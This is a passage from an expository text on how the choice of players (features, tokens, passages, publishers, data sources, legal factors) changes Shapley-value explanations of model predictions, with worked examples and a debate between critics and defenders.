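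By the earlier theorem on post-grouped sums, adding up the column scores of a categorical feature is safe if the feature has its own additive term in the model and is independent of the other features. Otherwise, the simplest remedy is to encode the feature inside the model. Patel's forest uses 106 columns, but KernelSHAP works with only the 12 original features, and the software converts each categorical feature into columns after KernelSHAP has set its value. This gives occupation one score instead of 15 and prevents KernelSHAP from creating artificial people with two occupations.

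Methods that treat the model as a black box can group a category's encoded columns into one player. TreeSHAP works from the model's trees, which contain the encoded columns. According to Amoukou and colleagues, TreeSHAP could handle categories only by adding up the columns' scores at the time they wrote. Their own software can treat the columns as one player, but it took about a minute to compute 1,000 explanations on UCI Adult, compared with three seconds for TreeSHAP.

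Patel also deleted the education-num column before training, because it records education level as a number and the data already contain it as a category. Keeping both would have split one piece of information between two players. A published benchmark can therefore contain an exact copy of a feature, like the one Kumar and colleagues constructed for their argument.

### Words, passages and sources

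Tabular data is already divided into columns that can serve as players, but when a language model answers a question from documents, the players could be tokens (words or parts of words), sentences, passages, whole documents or their publishers.

The choice of unit can change scores even when the text stays the same. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if the model has document A and the relevant evidence from document B, and 0 otherwise. If each document is one player, each gets 1/2. Now suppose the retrieval system splits B into two passages.

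| Where B's evidence is | A | B's passages together |
|---|---|---|
| In one passage only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Half in each passage | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| In both passages, because they overlap | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Document B's score depends on where document A is cut. B's score rises if the cut separates two pieces of evidence that are both necessary. It falls if the passages overlap and each contains all the evidence, because the second passage then acts as a copy of the first.

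Researchers have proposed several units but have not settled on one. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) computes hierarchical scores to find important tokens in contexts thousands of tokens long. *TokenShapley* (2025) argues for tokens because sentence-level scores may provide incomplete evidence, for example when a reader wants to check exactly which part of a medical database led to a recommendation.

Users who score tokens often want a score for a whole passage. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a method that turns TokenShapley's token scores into passage scores by adding up the positive ones and ignoring the rest. A passage whose two tokens score 5 and −4 therefore gets 5, not 1. To decide whether the model relied on a passage or on what it had learned in training, the paper then checks whether the passage's share of all the scores is at least 1/k, where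 k is the number of passages.

The result of this test depends on how the text is divided. Suppose three passages score 6, 5 and 1. The second has 42 per cent of the total, which is above the threshold of 33 per cent, so it counts as a source of the answer. Splitting it into two passages that score 2.5 each gives each half 21 per cent of the total and lowers the threshold to 25 per cent. Neither half then counts as a source, although every token's score is unchanged.

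Retrieved documents often duplicate each other's content because a search engine selects them for the same question. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values for retrieved documents, and one step of its method assumes that the documents are independent. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic because of the duplication.

*MaxShapley* (2025) accounts for overlap between sources in its value function. It breaks an answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. A coalition's value for a point is the score of its best source, and its total value is the weighted sum over all points. Suppose one source supports a point with a score of 0.9 and another with 0.6. Their Shapley values for that point are 0.6 and 0.3. If the owner of the weaker source submits an exact copy of it, the better source gets 0.5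 and the two copies get 0.2 each. The owner's total rises from 0.3 to 0.4, as the formula for substitutes predicts, so copying can still increase an owner's credit even though the method gives more credit to better sources.

Direct measurements of these effects are scarce. The most detailed are in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to pay publishers when an AI system answers questions from their articles. The researchers collected 1,974 answers to search queries about the war between Iran and the United States, all from one hour in June 2026. A language model divided the articles into facts and comments, and the researchers merged those with the same meaning, which reduced 377,238 items to 64,419. The average answer cited about 11 of these merged items.

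The players are publishers, and the researchers compare three ways to value a coalition. Suppose an answer uses two facts. Publisher A reported one, and B and C both reported the other, B before C.

| A coalition's value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the facts it can supply | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Share of the facts its members reported first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 if it can supply every fact, otherwise 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

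Under the first two rules, the facts don't interact, so C's duplicate report doesn't affect A. Under the third, the facts are complements, and C's report raises A's share from 1/2 to 2/3.

In the real data, the scores depended heavily on which publishers were in the game. Among the articles retrieved for a query, 86 per cent of the cited items seemed to have only one publisher. Across the whole collection, only 27 per cent did, and the average cited item had 22. If only one publisher is retrieved for a fact, it gets full credit in the smaller game but might get a twentieth of the credit in the larger one.

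In the smaller game, few duplicates were visible, so the choice of rule changed the results by less than one percentage point. In the larger game, established news organisations got 42 per cent of the credit when all publishers of a fact shared it equally, and between 46 and 50 per cent when only the first publisher received it. The second figure is a range because some publication times were missing. Equal sharing also favoured commentary over news, because fewer publishers carry the same comment.

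Using individual articles instead of publishers as the players changed the scores by only 0.14 per cent of the total credit. Under equal sharing, the change matters only when a publisher reports the same fact in several articles. The publisher can then gain credit, as the seller in the earlier data market did by offering her feature twice. The small difference suggests that this seldom had much effect here, but a search that returns many updates from the same news site could give a different result.

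The results also depend on whether the software recognises two sentences as the same fact. Under equal sharing, one missed or mistaken match changes a publisher's share of a widely reported fact only slightly, say from 1/20 to 1/21. Mobius and colleagues warn that under the all-or-nothing rule, the same error can determine whether a publisher gets a large share or nothing, because a publisher whose wording the software fails to match seems to be the only source of its fact.

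## Whether dependence on the players counts against Shapley explanations

Critics and defenders of Shapley explanations agree that the scores depend on the choice of players. Critics think this undermines the main argument for using Shapley values. Defenders reply that every explanation depends on such choices, and that analysts can state the ones they make.

### Uniqueness within one list of players

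Shapley explanations are appealing partly because only one division of credit satisfies the axioms, which can make that division seem like the correct one. Kumar and colleagues object that someone has to choose the players before this uniqueness theorem applies. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), for example, fixes the player set before stating the axioms.

Suppose one analyst lists a feature and its copy as separate players, while another groups them. Each can prove that their scores are the only ones that satisfy the axioms for their list, yet the two may give a third feature different scores. The theorem doesn't determine which list is right. Under the conditional rule, neither does the model, because an analyst may add any measured quantity as a player, even one the model never uses.

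Under the interventional rule, inputs that the function ignores get zero and don't affect the other scores, so the function's own inputs are a natural list of players. This only partly settles the choice, because a programmer decides what those inputs are. If the function itself converts a person's region into several columns, region is one input. If the conversion happens beforehand, each column is a separate input, although the predictions are the same.

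### When either of two causes is enough

Kumar and colleagues also argue that adding up shares misdescribes some kinds of causes. Their example comes from a survey by Miller, who draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton. A species of beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Lipton argues that temperature explains the long wings better than either mutation does, even if we know which mutation was responsible, because temperature is necessary and neither mutation is.

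Suppose a model outputs 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, and we compare a beetle that has both mutations with one that has neither and lives at a normal temperature. The interventional rule gives temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. This agrees with Lipton's ranking, but we can't tell from the scores that either mutation would have been enough. A model that adds 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation gets the same scores, yet removing one mutation lowers its output by 1/6 and leaves the beetle model's output unchanged.

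Temperature's score also depends on the number of sufficient mutations. It rises to 4/5 with four mutations, although temperature was already necessary with two. If the beetle has only one mutation, temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each, which contradicts Lipton's ranking. Grouping the two mutations as one player produces the same tie, so grouping does not answer this objection.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difficulty to averaging. Each marginal contribution measures one contrast, such as what a mutation adds once the temperature is right. People usually care about a few of these contrasts, but a Shapley value averages all of them. A defender can fairly reply that the scores divide an output and were never meant to identify necessary causes, but then a reader who wants to know which causes were necessary or sufficient needs another method.

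### Using the scores to select features

Many analysts use Shapley values to decide which features to keep in a model. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) argue in *Shapley values for feature selection* that the axioms can work against this goal, using toy counterexamples. In an invented example, three people share a taxi along a single route. Alone they would pay 3, 7 and 10, and a group pays only for its longest trip, so their Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. If the passengers were features, the third alone would provide the full value of 10, yet the other two would receive 4 of it between them.

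In the other case, one feature is worth 2, a second is worth 8, and the third is a copy of the second, so their Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4. An analyst who keeps the two highest-scoring features keeps both copies, which are worth 8 together, whereas the first feature and one copy would be worth 10. Symmetry requires the copies to score equally, and efficiency requires the scores to add up to the value of the full set, although the analyst is looking for a smaller set.

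Other statisticians share these doubts. *Feature Importance* (2023) asks why importance should be additive when features interact, and why the axioms should refer to every possible submodel. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that Shapley values can give importance to irrelevant variables and are therefore unreliable for scientific discovery.

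A defender can answer that selection and attribution are different tasks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that selection methods output a set of features rather than a division of credit, so the Shapley axioms don't apply to them directly. Similar axioms for selection don't lead to a unique method.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this defence because its authors doubt that the scores have any meaning that would not mislead decision-makers. For example, let A and B be independent fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let a model output 1 if A = 1 and 5B if A = 0. When A = B = 1, changing B alone does not change the output. But B still gets a score of 0.625, because knowing B changes the expected output when A is unknown.

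That score is misleading as an answer to "Would changing B alone change this output?" but reasonable as part of an account of why the output differs from the average, 1.75. The selection critique is strong evidence against choosing features by their Shapley rank, but weaker evidence against using the scores to divide a prediction among features.

### Different players, different questions

The defence starts from the idea that every explanation uses some vocabulary. A doctor may ask how much a patient's blood tests contributed to a predicted risk, or how much the cholesterol test did. These are different questions, so their answers can differ without either being wrong.

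*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats dependence on a baseline, the reference input that an explanation compares a case with, as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or claim that their result is canonical. The same standard could apply to players. The survey's reporting checklist already includes stating what counts as a feature and how features were grouped. It also includes checking that two methods explain the same output at the same level of detail before concluding that they disagree.

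Stating the choice of players doesn't make it a good one, however, because an organisation could openly report a partition that hides its use of a sensitive feature, and few applicants would notice. Using several groupings, as Jullum and colleagues recommend, makes this easier to detect. But ten features have 115,975 possible partitions, so the analyst still needs a reason for choosing which ones to try.

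Kumar and colleagues conclude by calling for methods designed for specific uses, and defenders of Shapley explanations also say that the purpose should guide the choice of players. They disagree about whether a purpose narrows the choice enough for an analyst to justify a player set and criticise a bad one, or whether even a well-defined question may have many equally valid answers. Three possible criteria for choosing players are what a person can change, what came from one data source, and what a law names.

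### What a person can change

An applicant who was refused a loan may want to know what to do differently. Paying off a debt changes the amount owed, the monthly payments and the ratio of debt to income. Treating these three features as one player gives a score for the whole change and avoids combinations in which only one of them changes.

But actions do not always divide features into separate groups. A better-paid job also changes the ratio of debt to income, so that column belongs with both actions, but a partition can put it in only one group. The analyst could calculate the ratio inside the model and use debt and income as the players, but many other columns have no such formula.

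Even with suitable players, a Shapley value does not measure the effect of an action. Suppose the interventional rule uses a single background case in the game (10, 10, 30). Changing A to its value in that case lowers the prediction by 20, but A's score is 15, the average of that 20 and the 10 that A adds without B.

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a Shapley value can mislead even though there is only one feature, so the choice of players can't be the cause. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0 and the prediction at x = 1 is 2, so someone with x = 1 gets a Shapley value of 2. This person might think that a higher x would raise the prediction, but the prediction is already at its maximum. Computing the model's output after each feasible action is a better way to advise someone on what to change.

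### What came from one data source

Jullum and colleagues suggest using data sources as players when developers have built many columns from a few sources. A bank might turn one account history into hundreds of averages, trends and maximums. If the account history is one player, its score doesn't depend on how many of these columns the developers created. The analyst can also check the grouping against records of where each column came from.

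Grouping features by source suits someone who wants to know how much a prediction relied on each source. It is less clear how to group columns that combine sources, such as a debt-to-income ratio with debt from a credit bureau and income from an application form. Two sources can also supply the same fact, such as an income that both the applicant and the employer report. Grouping by source then puts the copies in different groups.

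A single source may also be too broad for a useful explanation. A credit report contains late payments, current debts and the age of each account, so an applicant would learn little from a single Shapley value for the whole report, a problem recognised in US credit law.

### What a law names

Miroshnikov and colleagues mention a US rule on refused credit, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They say it requires lenders to explain any attributes in the model that contributed to a refusal.

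Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender must either give its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones, but the lender doesn't have to report every contribution or divide the whole score.

The CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.9* limits the choice of players. The reasons a lender gives must describe factors it actually considered or scored. This seems to rule out a feature that the model never uses, even if its conditional score is high. Saying that the decision used a credit report is not specific enough, so a data source can be too broad a player. The lender also can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

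An appendix to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, is even stricter about wording. Ticking the closest reason on a standard form is not enough. A lender that considers only bank references, for example, must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

These requirements still leave the lender some choice. According to the comments, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. Suppose late payments lower an applicant's score by 12 points, debt by 8, income by 7, time in the current job by 6 and savings by 5. If the model instead has three near-identical columns for late payments, each lowering the score by 4 points, a list of the four largest deductions leaves late payments out. That list would omit a principal reason, so the rule gives the lender grounds to group the columns. But the comments do not define how similar columns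 must be to count as one factor.

The comments also allow different methods for finding the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people at or just above the passing score, or with the average for all applicants. The table shows an invented case.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the passing score | Average of all applicants |
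|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Payment history | 10 | 22 | 30 |

Payment history has the larger gap in the first comparison (12 points against 10), but income has the larger gap in the second (25 against 20). If the scoring system adds points for each factor, these gaps are the interventional Shapley values with signs reversed, using the comparison group as the background data. The regulator therefore accepts two methods that can give different main reasons for the same refusal.

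The credit rule partly supports both sides. It shows that an explanation's purpose can rule out some player sets, such as one that treats a whole credit report as a single factor. But it does not select a unique set, and it allows more than one ranking.

### Players who are people

In economics, the players are usually people or firms that exist before anyone calculates a Shapley value, but merging them can still change the division. In Shapley's glove market with two left gloves and one right, each owner of a left glove gets 1/6 of a dollar and the owner of the right glove gets 2/3. If the owners of the left gloves agree to sell only together, their combined share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

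Jullum and colleagues point to game theorists who study this question with the Shapley group value. It measures how one group does against the remaining individual players, and can show whether a player does better in a group or alone.

The arithmetic is the same as for features, but a merger between people changes their situation. When the owners of the left gloves merge, they stop competing with each other, and their larger share reflects their stronger bargaining position. Grouping features leaves the model unchanged. Dependence on the players is therefore easier to defend in economics, where new scores can describe a new situation. For features, a defender has to show that the new scores help answer a useful question.

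### What a study of users would have to show

If some groupings are better for a given task, people should perform that task better with them. User studies give reasons for caution about Shapley explanations in general. In a 2020 study by Kaur and others, cited by Kumar and colleagues, many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for use. Weerts and others found no evidence in a 2019 study that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

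Showing people less information does not always help either. In a 2018 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, people who saw a transparent model with few features were better at simulating its predictions, but transparency made them worse at detecting large mistakes, apparently because of information overload. None of these three studies compares different groupings of the same features, so they can't show which players an analyst should choose.

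A useful study would change the players while keeping the model, predictions and value function the same. Participants would need tasks with known answers, such as identifying which action would reverse a refusal or whether the model uses a sensitive feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a way to create such answers for text models. Researchers add a shortcut to the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the explanation ranks it highly.

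The study would also need to compare meaningful groups with random groups of the same number and sizes. Otherwise, an advantage for meaningful groups might arise only because a chart with five bars is easier to read than one with fifty. Some tasks should depend on a detail that grouping hides, so that the study measures the drawbacks of grouping as well as the benefits.

If people consistently did better with one grouping on one task and with a different grouping on another, that would support the defenders' view that the purpose should determine the players. The critics would have a stronger case if people reached conflicting answers on the same task using several reasonable groupings, and couldn't tell which grouping to trust without already knowing the correct answer.
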